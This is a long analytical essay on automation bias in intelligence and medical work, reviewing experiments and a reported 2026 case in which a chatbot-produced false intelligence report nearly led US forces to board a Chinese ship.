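Another review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), found that saliency maps helped people judge the AI more often than they helped people judge an image. The AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the kind of explanation made little difference. An agency might therefore benefit more from giving maps to the engineers who test a detector than to the analysts who use it. An engineer comparing hundreds of maps could discover that the detector responds to the concrete pads under launchers,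 which an analyst looking at one vehicle would probably miss.

Written explanations can also make checking easier or harder. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared formats in a randomized experiment with radiologists covering 2,020 assessments. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best diagnostic performance, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the results. A list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This may be because radiologists can compare each step of the reasoning with the image, whereas a list gives them several plausible answers and less to check. The ranked list of target matches in the 1996 silhouette experiment may have misled people in the same way.

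### Explanations for overhead imagery

No published experiment appears to have tested whether saliency maps or other explanations help professional imagery analysts catch a machine's errors. The nearest evidence involves other people and other tasks. Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied people matching images with AI help and found that visual explanations affected neither their performance nor their confidence. People who knew more about AI did better at the task but relied on the explanations less.

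In a 2023 project, researchers asked people to find buildings damaged by natural disasters in satellite images and explain their assessments. They then showed these explanations to other people doing the same task, as if an AI had written them. Explanations that described causes improved accuracy and helped people rely less on the AI when it was wrong. This is encouraging, but people who had looked at the damage wrote the explanations. An AI that misreads an image might describe damage that isn't there just as fluently.

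But when the supposed AI assessed the damage correctly and pointed to the wrong place, the causal explanations could also lead people to invent reasons why that place was right.

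## Whether training and accountability reduce the errors

An agency can also try to change how its analysts respond to a machine's output by warning them that people rely too much on machines, teaching them how a particular tool fails, or letting them see it fail in practice. These methods can have different effects, because an analyst may know that a detector misses launchers under netting and still not look for netting.

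### Warnings and orders to check

Skitka's NASA report includes a second cockpit experiment, in which 144 students flew either alone or in pairs. The aid, its failures and the basic briefing were much the same as in the first experiment. Some students were told only that they could check the aid's directives, and others that they must. A third group was told that they must check, and was also taught that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what errors result, and how to avoid them.

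The warned students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. Skitka reports that the warned group did better than both others. But each group had only 32 crews, and judging by her means and standard deviations, the gap between 2.59 and 3.31 could be chance. The warning may therefore have added little to the order to check. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, which made no difference.

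None of the instructions significantly affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, possibly because a directive from the aid prompts people to check it, while nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid misses.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since even the warned students followed 43 percent of the wrong directives. She does not report how they responded to correct directives, so the warning may have made them distrust the aid generally rather than spot its mistakes better.

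### Letting people see the machine fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people about an automated aid's failures with letting them experience some. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid caught all ten faults for half the students and missed two of the ten for the rest, who then received feedback on which faults they had detected.

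In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and finally gave a false diagnosis.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and saw misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The percentages in the first row appear to represent eight of ten students and two of 11, but even with so few people, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The students who had seen misses were also more watchful before anything went wrong, looking up about 19 pieces of information a minute while the aid was reporting no fault, compared with 14 for the others.

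By the second miss, the students who had only heard a warning had nearly caught up with the trained students, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first miss. The training therefore prevented about one error per trained student in this simulation. It could prevent more for an imagery analyst, who may never find out about an overlooked launcher and so never learn from the mistake.

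Seeing the aid miss faults did not protect students from its false diagnosis. Students who caught the false diagnosis had checked an average of 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so a rule requiring them to open the evidence would not have helped these students.

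Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during practice. Students who had seen these errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing wrong. Another 2008 laboratory study, of 24 people, also found that exposure to failures improved checking, and that people who followed false advice tended to have checked least. The researchers recommended this kind of training but warned that it might not remove the problem completely.

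Imagery analysts who practice only on examples where the software has boxed something that isn't a target may learn to check boxes without learning to search the rest of the image. To teach both skills, a practice set would also need to include targets the software missed.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasts, because Bahner's students took the test on the same day as the training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures affected people particularly strongly. An analyst who sees six months of correct boxes after training may go back to checking very little.

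### A half-hour course for intelligence analysts

The best experiment on training working intelligence analysts tested a related skill, telling photographs from AI-generated images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) had 32 US government analysts each judge 40 images, take a 30-minute course and then judge 40 more, with no time limit. This produced 2,544 usable judgments. The course taught the analysts where image generators tend to go wrong, such as in hands, lettering, shadows and skin texture, and warned them not to rely on any single clue.

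Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 72 percent. They attribute this mainly to a 14.2-point gain on real images. That gain would be unusual, because earlier courses often made people more suspicious of real images.

Those figures probably misstate the gains. One group of analysts saw image set A before the course and set B after it, while the other saw them in the opposite order. The reported gains are the difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy. If the course helped both groups equally, its effect would cancel out, leaving only the difference in difficulty between the sets. A better measure is the difference in accuracy on the same set before and after training, which can be calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

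| Images | Set A, before / after | Set B, before / after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% / 78% | 68% / 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real | 67% / 71% | 61% / 63% | 3 points |
| AI-generated | 78% / 87% | 77% / 84% | 8 points |

On this calculation, the gain was between five and six points and came more from AI-generated images than from real ones. The paper's signal detection analysis, which averages over the two orders, is consistent with these smaller figures. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well analysts could tell the two kinds of image apart, rose by 0.36 (p = .003). Analysts also became slightly more willing to call an image AI-generated, but this shift was not significant. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because no group took both tests without the course.

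The experiment shows that a short course can probably improve a visual judgment, but not that it reduces automation bias, because the analysts received no advice from a machine. The course might still reduce automation bias indirectly, since an analyst who can spot a malformed hand has a reason to doubt a detector that labels the image "real". Researchers could test this by showing trained and untrained analysts a detector's label for each image, making some labels wrong, and comparing how often each group follows the wrong labels.

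### Answering for accuracy

Training may achieve little if analysts have no reason to use it. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task like their earlier one. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than students who were not held accountable for anything. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, did not bring the same benefit. People probably put their effort into whatever they expect to have to explain, so a unit that asks its analysts only about late reports may get faster reports without fewer errors.

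Professionals may respond less to demands for accountability. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots flew simulated flights with automation failures, and making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation did better. But they may have been more careful to begin with, in which case imposing accountability on other pilots would not make them perform as well.

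*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat search in which 52 undergraduates had an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the aid's reliability made no difference among students who were held accountable. Accountability may have helped students catch the less reliable aid's mistakes, but it could also have produced this result by making students with the more reliable aid reject more of its correct advice.

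A ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants is a useful comparison for all-source analysts, although it did not test reliance on machines. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy became more accurate than those held accountable only for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for reasoning made forecasters better at sharing knowledge. An agency can hold analysts accountable for accuracy only when it eventually learns the truth, so it would have to judge many assessments by their reasoning instead.

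### Answering for disagreement

Analysts who are held accountable for accuracy have a reason to overrule a machine they think is wrong, but if they have to explain their decisions only when they disagree with it, they have a reason to agree.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability p that a machine's label is wrong. Wrongly overruling the label would bring blame B, and wrongly accepting it would bring blame b. An analyst who wants to avoid blame will overrule the machine only if

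p > B / (B + b)

If wrongly overruling the machine and wrongly accepting its answer bring equal blame, an analyst trying to minimize blame overrules it when it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overruling it brings four times as much blame, the analyst has to be more than 80 percent sure that the machine is wrong. An analyst who is 70 percent sure that an object the machine labeled a launcher is a water tank would then still report a launcher.

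Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested something similar with radiologists, who read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. They worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results supposedly from different AI programs, but the researchers had written the results and made 12 of the 90 wrong. The researchers said that the AI results would not be saved in one of these sessions and would be saved in the other two. In the last of those two, a box also marked the suspicious area on any X-ray labeled abnormal.

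The table shows radiologists' error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

| Condition | Missed cancers | Unneeded follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results greatly increased both missed cancers and unneeded follow-ups, even when radiologists thought the results would not be kept. Keeping the results on file seemed to increase errors slightly more, though this further increase was statistically significant for unneeded follow-ups (p = .03) but not for missed cancers (p = .13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists feel safer agreeing with an AI result on file because the case could go to court.

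The analysis covered only five radiologists, so the difference between keeping and deleting is about two of 40 judgments on healthy patients and one of 20 on cancers. The session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read every X-ray three times, so the lower rate of missed cancers in that session may not be due to the boxes. The radiologists also faced no real legal risk, and a record that could be used against them might influence them more.

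The experiment also made the radiologists somewhat accountable for accuracy. In every session, the researchers told them that their performance would be compared with their colleagues'. They still followed most of the wrong "abnormal" results. The experiment can't show whether the accountability helped, because it had no comparison group that wasn't told this.

An intelligence agency needs to keep its detector's output to find out how often analysts accept wrong labels. It could store those records in a log for testing the software, separate from the one supervisors use to judge analysts. Investigators would still want the log after a serious mistake, so analysts might not believe a promise to keep it separate.

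Analysts who expect to be punished for every machine error they accept will reject more correct cues. Research on responsibility suggests that managers may blame people for bad outcomes even when those people were right to trust the system. A fair reviewer would consider what the analyst could see at the time and how reliable the machine had been on similar images.

### Changing the order of work

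Procedures may help more than instructions because they don't depend on an analyst remembering to be careful. For example, analysts could record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In the searches for rare cancers, this reduced misses overall. It seems to protect less against wrong advice, since the radiologists in Milan followed altered AI advice almost as often when they made their own reading first as when they saw the advice from the start.

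The main drawback of judging first is that someone has to search every image in full. In a wide-area search, where the detector is meant to spare analysts thousands of empty tiles, this would remove most of the benefit. Judging first makes more sense for a known missile base that an analyst will examine closely anyway. A unit could also use it on a small random sample of other scenes to measure how analysts perform without the detector.

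Skitka's student pairs made no fewer errors than students working alone. A second reader should help if the two people make independent errors. If each accepts half of the machine's wrong labels, both will accept only a quarter. But the "co-pilots" watched the same display and received the same directives, so their errors may not have been independent, and they had 75 multiplication problems to work on. People may also try less hard when someone else shares the job. Skitka cites an experiment on spotting brief flashes in which people in three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

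An independent second reader should see the image without the machine's marks or the first reader's verdict. A second reading roughly doubles the reading time and usually turns up few disagreements. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites disagreement rates of 1 to 3 percent among radiologists reading an ordinary mix of X-rays. An agency might reserve second readings for reports that could lead to a strike. That would catch some false reports of launchers, but not launchers that the first reader failed to report.

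Managers could also plant errors in daily work by adding wrong boxes to some images and removing correct boxes from others, then tell analysts which errors they missed. This is promising because students in Bahner's study became more watchful after a miss they knew about. Repeating the exercise every few weeks might also stop the benefit from fading. However, there seems to be no published test of it on working analysts.

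Planting errors to test analysts has risks. A false launcher could end up in a real report unless someone removes it in time, and too many planted errors would lead analysts to distrust a good detector. If there are few enough to avoid that distrust, there may be too few to measure an analyst's performance precisely.

### What official texts ask for

Governments have mostly asked for training. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI. The training should help them understand the AI's capabilities and limitations well enough to make sound judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues similarly recommend qualification standards for how well users understand a system.

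*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) calls for training intelligence analysts in basic AI literacy, without the technical courses needed to build AI tools. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay that has not been peer reviewed, argues that most analysts get little training in what such outputs represent or how to evaluate them.

Analysts need to know a system's limitations. Someone who doesn't know that a detector was trained without snow scenes has no particular reason to doubt it in snow. But all of Bahner's students knew that the aid could fail, and most of those who had only heard about it overlooked the first fault it missed, even though they could have passed a written test on the system's limitations beforehand.

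Kahn and colleagues describe the US Army's management of the Patriot missile system as biased toward the machine and the Navy's management of Aegis as biased toward the human. They conclude that organizations can reduce automation bias but that accidents remain possible, especially under stress. Because the two services operate different weapons in different settings, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from training.

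A qualification standard based more closely on the experimental evidence would test what analysts do with the tool. Examiners could give each analyst images with correct boxes, wrong boxes and unmarked targets, then score all three so that nobody could pass by rejecting every box. They would have to repeat the test when the software changed. Preparing it would cost much more than an online course, because someone would have to establish what is in every image.

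## Reliance on language-model summaries and assessments

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can now summarize field reports, intercepts and news. *SmartBook* (2023), for example, describes a system that drafts situation reports for intelligence analysts. Testing analysts on written summaries is harder than testing them on images, because the examiner must also decide which facts in the source material the analysts needed to see.

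*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024), a feasibility study, divides an analyst's work into gathering evidence, building an argument from it and writing up the result. A detector does part of the gathering, whereas a chatbot can attempt all three steps, so an analyst may receive a conclusion without having examined any of the evidence.

### What a summary leaves out

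When a language model leaves a report out of a summary, nothing on the screen shows that the report exists, whereas an analyst can still find a launcher in an image after a detector misses it. Missing a fact because the summary left it out is an omission error, and repeating a false statement from the summary is a commission error.

Suppose a model condenses 200 field reports into 40 statements, each with a 98 percent chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are correct is only about 45 percent. Any false statements read as smoothly as the rest, so the analyst can't tell the error rate from the prose. An agency could measure the rate on test questions, but it might be quite different for reports in another language or about an unfamiliar kind of cargo.

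Checking a summary's statements takes much less time than finding its omissions. If each of the 40 statements cites its source and takes two minutes to compare with it, the analyst can check them all in 80 minutes. To find omissions, the analyst has to reread the 200 reports, which at three minutes each would take ten hours and repeat the work the summary was supposed to save. Reading 20 of them at random would take an hour and have a 10 percent chance of including any particular report that the model left out.

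A summary has to leave things out, so an omission isn't always an error. The analyst might also have missed the same report without the summary. Suppose an analyst has an hour and can read only 20 of 200 reports in that time. They would probably choose better than at random, but a summary that mentions an important report 80 percent of the time could still be a large improvement. A fair experiment would give one group the summary and another the sources, allow both the same time, and compare the facts each group missed.

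If a summary doesn't mention something, that is some evidence that the reports don't contain it, just as the lack of a box on an image is some evidence that no object is there. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that one of the reports contradicts the main account, and the summary mentions no such report. If the model would mention one 80 percent of the time, the analyst should lower that estimate to about 8 percent. But if the model tends to omit a lone dissenting report and would mention it only 20 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 26 percent. Analysts will seldom know which rate is closer to the model's actual one.

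Some omissions happen before the model writes anything. *LLM Augmentations* points out that intelligence questions can involve hundreds of documents, sometimes more than a model can process at once. Other software may then select the passages, and if it selects poorly, even an accurate summary of them will miss relevant material. The wording of the analyst's question can also cause omissions. If an analyst asks for evidence that a factory makes missile parts, a chatbot may list all of it without mentioning that the factory also makes tractors.

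### Experts who review secret documents

Derivative classifiers are technical experts, though not intelligence analysts, who decide how secret a document is by comparing it with an official guide. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) tested how they respond to right and wrong machine suggestions at Sandia National Laboratories. None of the suggestions came from a language model. One program scored documents using key terms that distinguished classified from unclassified ones, and another matched documents to rules from the guide.

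In the first experiment, 14 reviewers judged 24 one-paragraph excerpts about a weapon system, 16 of which were classified. Half the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. The researchers told each reviewer that the final decision was the reviewer's own.

Reviewers were better at telling classified from unclassified text (a higher d′) with correct suggestions than with no suggestions, and worse with wrong ones. The clearest harm came when the key-term program labeled a classified excerpt "unclassified", displayed a score and highlighted the terms it had found. Accuracy on those excerpts was 25 percent lower than without suggestions. For security reasons, Stites and colleagues report only relative changes in accuracy, so if reviewers could spot 80 percent of classified excerpts alone, they would have spotted 60 percent with these wrong suggestions.

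When the rule-matching program made the same mistake, it showed no rules or highlighted terms, and accuracy did not fall significantly. Stites and colleagues conclude that reviewers were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when the program gave them more information. Reviewers may have taken the highlighting to mean that the program had assessed the sensitive terms as harmless. But the two programs differed in other ways, and the design implies that each reviewer saw only two classified excerpts with each program's wrong label, so the 25 percent drop is based on about 28 judgments.

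Reviewers also took longer to clear an unclassified excerpt when the software had wrongly labeled it classified, probably because they read it more closely. Correct suggestions saved no time on these short excerpts.

Suggestions did save time in the second experiment, in which seven reviewers worked with whole documents of up to 113 pages and an interactive version of the guide. Only the rule-matching program made suggestions. On classified documents, correct suggestions doubled accuracy and cut the average time by 42 percent. Reviewers had to get both the level and the category of secrecy right. If the doubling compares group averages, they were right about these documents at most half the time without suggestions.

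The second experiment shows very little about how wrong suggestions affect accuracy. Accuracy with them was 14 percent higher than with no suggestion, but the plausible range runs from 85 percent lower to 113 percent higher. Each reviewer saw at most two documents with wrong suggestions, and these were different documents from the ones with correct suggestions. Reviewers were more confident when they accepted a wrong suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. If this holds more widely, a supervisor who rechecks only the decisions reviewers feel unsure about will miss many of the accepted errors.

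The Sandia reviewers also had an advantage over someone reading a chatbot's summary, because they had the whole document in front of them. In the second experiment, they could click an annotation to go to the passage that had triggered a rule.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) used a language model in their study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School. They gave 1,372 lay participants, in a university laboratory or online, seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten cents comes to mind.

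Participants could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that participants answered correctly in two of the three experiments.

| Experiment | Without chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
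|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80 percent of the time.

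That 80 percent overstates the harm, because many of these people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points overall. If that drop came only from the 53 percent of cases in which people consulted the chatbot, accuracy fell by about 27 points in those cases. So about 27 of every 80 wrong answers that people took from the chatbot probably replaced correct ones.

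The experiments also can't show how closely people checked the chatbot's answers. Someone who worked through a puzzle and made the usual mistake would count as having surrendered if the chatbot then made the same mistake. Shaw and Nave present surrender as something deeper than automation bias, in which people stop reasoning altogether, but they measured it by counting commission errors.

In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for participants without reward or feedback. Shaw and Nave conclude that reward and feedback reduced cognitive surrender. But participants who received them were also much better at the puzzles on their own, and wrong chatbot answers still lowered their accuracy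 by 19 points, compared with 12 for the others. The difference between those losses could be due to chance, but there is no sign that reward and feedback reduced the harm. Analysts also seldom learn within seconds whether they were right.

In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate but no more likely to follow wrong answers. They followed 72 percent of the wrong answers with the limit and 75 percent without it. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

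Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, from 65 to 77 percent in the first experiment, though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. An analyst who feels surer after consulting a chatbot might write "highly likely" where the evidence supports only "likely", and the report's readers would have no way to tell.

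Analysts can also decline to give a judgment when the evidence is insufficient. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice makes people less willing to decline, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. In intelligence work, this reluctance could matter as much as choosing the wrong answer, since a chatbot can supply a plausible conclusion on almost any question.

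### The false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026) describes the most serious known case of this kind. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

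An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about information on the ship's cargo manifest. That information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called the operation off.

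This account rests on unnamed sources, and some details have more support than others. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Only one source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The second claim is a judgment about what China would have done, which nobody can check.

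CNN could not determine what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also did not immediately respond to a request, so the account has been neither officially confirmed nor denied.

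Outlets that relayed CNN's story also differ on how the intelligence reached the chatbot, which affects whether the analyst could have caught the error. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes the analyst as feeding the signals intelligence into the chatbot. Others, including Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, describe the system as combining open sources with intelligence held in government databases. An analyst who supplied the intercepts could at least have reread them, whereas one whose software found them may never have seen them.

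### Where the checks failed

The analyst was the first person who could have stopped the error. Accepting the chatbot's account of the cargo was a commission error, but whether it was automation bias depends on what else the analyst could see. If the manifest plainly listed harmless machinery, the analyst gave the chatbot far too much weight. If it listed a part that both factories and nuclear programs use, a careful analyst without the chatbot might have made the same mistake. CNN couldn't identify the cargo, so its report doesn't establish whether this was automation bias, or whether the chatbot invented something or misread something real.

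The second use of AI added no evidence but probably made the error harder to notice. A chatbot's answer is recognizable on a screen, whereas military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as reliable, as Ynetnews notes. Officials apparently had to discover that AI was involved, which suggests that the report didn't make this clear. A label like the one NGA puts on its machine-generated products would have alerted them, but it would not have identified the wrong statement.

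The report then went to people who could act on it. The published accounts mention no review of the analyst's work before distribution, though there may have been one. A colleague who read only the finished text would have had little chance of catching the error, because the false statement was about the cargo and the evidence about the cargo was in the manifest and the intercepts.

Officials caught the error only when they went back to the intelligence behind the report. They probably did so because boarding a Chinese ship is unusually dangerous. A false report that only feeds a briefing or a database may never get that scrutiny, so the errors that come to light could be a small and unrepresentative share of the total.

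The check also came very late, and the analyst's office had every reason to make it before sending the report. If comparing the report with the manifest and the intercepts takes two hours, it would take the same two hours on the first day, before any aircraft are in the air, as on the last.

One of CNN's sources also said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but apparently gave no number. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce and share reports faster. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials familiar with the systems said that there is no single standard for checking what the systems produce. The lack of a single standard would help explain how such a report could get so far, but it doesn't show which rules applied to this analyst.

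Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that several sources said younger analysts are more likely to trust these tools without enough questioning. This impression is plausible, but the sources offered no comparison, and the accounts do not give the age of the analyst in this case.

### The case for using these tools

One false report can't show that chatbots make intelligence worse, because nobody outside the government knows how many accurate reports chatbots have helped produce or how many errors analysts make without them. Analysts have made grave errors without chatbots. In *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, describes the case of "Curveball", a source who made up virtually all the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed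 mobile biological weapons facilities. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers never heard about signs that he was lying.

The experiments also found large benefits when the machine was right. Even in the Wharton puzzles, where the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it averaged about 51 percent correct, against 46 percent for those without. If people with access had behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot would have helped on average as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time.

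That break-even point counts every puzzle equally, but some errors in intelligence reports do far more harm than others. If a chatbot saves analysts an hour on each of 1,000 routine reports and causes one false report, the trade is good if the false report wastes a day of someone's time but terrible if it starts a battle at sea. Agencies could keep much of the benefit by allowing chatbot drafts for routine work and requiring a second person to check serious claims against the sources before anyone acts on them.

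A tool can also help by reviewing an analyst's draft instead of writing it. IARPA's *REASON* describes a research program for software that suggests evidence the analyst has not considered, including contrary evidence, and points out strengths and weaknesses in the draft's argument. The software is not meant to do the analysis or write the report. Such a tool might have shown an analyst who was relying on Curveball's story the doubts about him.

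This arrangement should reduce both kinds of error. The analyst has already formed a view, so they should be less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, and they can read the evidence each suggestion concerns. If the software fails to suggest an important report, the analyst is no worse off than without the software, unless they have stopped searching because they expect it to find everything.

IARPA planned to develop the software over nearly four years and have an independent team test whether it helps analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports. Its program description includes no results from those tests. To detect over-reliance, the testers would have to include questions for which the software fails to suggest the decisive report, and compare how often analysts find that report with and without the software.

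## What is known from operational units

No intelligence agency appears to have published a count of how often its analysts accept wrong machine outputs in their daily work. The available evidence comes from interviews, official inquiries and the press. In interviews, analysts can explain why they stopped trusting a tool and what happened when it failed. Investigators with access to logs and witnesses can work out who saw what, and in what order. Journalists sometimes learn things that no agency would announce, but their sources range from named officials to a single anonymous person repeating a colleague's story.

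These sources can't give an error rate unless someone has also counted the outputs that analysts handled correctly. Suppose a reporter finds ten false detections that a unit passed on. The unit's analysts accepted half of the false detections they saw if there were 20 in all, but only 0.5 percent if there were 2,000. All of these sources also miss errors that nobody discovered, since an analyst can't tell an interviewer about a launcher they don't know they overlooked.

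### What intelligence staff report about their tools

Dorton and Harper's 2022 study of trust in AI used the critical incident technique, in which interviewers ask people about specific events they experienced instead of their general opinions. Twenty-nine people from US military and intelligence organizations described 30 occasions when they had gained or lost trust in an AI system at work. The most common factors were how well the AI performed and how well people could understand it, and most incidents involved at least two factors.

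In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) re-examined the same incidents to see how other people had affected participants' trust in the AI. He found 27 such influences, 17 of them from before the participant had used the tool. In ten cases, trust depended on whether people who did the work had helped design the system, and in seven, on who had prepared the data. One participant complained that the analysts who labeled the training data could not say "I don't know" or record how confident they were. A model trained on forced guesses will tend to repeat the labelers' mistakes, and other analysts are a poor check on it because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

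A few incidents involved errors of reliance. Two participants lost trust in an AI because their colleagues had come to depend on it and no longer knew enough to notice its errors. One of them said the specialists who were supposed to supervise the system "aren't able to pick out errors".

Two other participants lost trust because colleagues had used outputs that were verifiably wrong. In one case, the participant's unit took a month or longer to work out the real answer, and by then other people had already adopted the AI's figure. The unit had to tell them to go back to their bosses and admit they had been wrong. It also gave its own answer as a range, which people found less satisfying than the AI's output.

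Analysts can also wrongly reject correct AI output. One participant heard from analysts elsewhere that an AI output must be inaccurate, but it turned out to be right. Another could not tell whether the AI had missed something or had flagged it and a colleague had dismissed the flag. A later investigator without logs would have little chance of distinguishing those two failures if people inside the unit can't.

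Participants chose events that they remembered as changing their trust, so two incidents out of 30 doesn't mean that colleagues misuse 7 percent of outputs. Two participants judged that their colleagues had lost skill, but nobody tested this. Dorton cautions that some of these influences may not concern trust, since someone who hears that the training data was bad has simply learned that the system may perform badly.

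MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, cites Dorton and Harper, among others, as evidence that people will work around or refuse an AI tool they don't trust, however well it performs. A set of questions for people assessing AI tools, also from MITRE (2024), quotes one of Dorton and Harper's participants, who spent hours a day combing through reports in a system, had trouble finding anything relevant, and used it less. This counts as under-use only if the system's output was worth the time spent searching.

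Another user quoted by MITRE said they would have trusted the AI more if it had a cleaner interface, and that the interface mattered more than the algorithm. A clean interface can help people find and check evidence, but it also increases automation bias if it makes them trust the output more when it is no more accurate.

Two other interview studies cover similar ground. Knack, Carter and Babuta (2022), in a report for the Alan Turing Institute, asked people in British national security what they would need to trust machine learning, and concluded that it depends on the setting in which they use it. Vogel, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis*, discuss the problems AI raises for collaboration, transparency, accountability and management. Neither study measures how often analysts accept wrong outputs.

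### "Accept, accept, accept"

The journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a book on Maven, describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a skeptic but later came around. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little indication of why the machine had flagged them (GZERO Media, *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets*, 2026).

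Manson knows the program well. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that she watched an unclassified demonstration of the system with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and spoke every Friday for a year to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven in its early years. There is no obvious reason to doubt that the soldier told her this.

His story shows that the behavior occurs outside laboratories, but it doesn't show whether he was making errors. Suppose he accepted 200 suggestions in a row. If 198 were real targets, he made two commission errors and saved a great deal of time. If 120 were real, he made 80 commission errors. Both cases would have felt much the same to him, especially if nobody told him afterwards which suggestions were wrong. He may also have used the suggestions too little when he was skeptical, in which case coming to trust them was partly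 an improvement.

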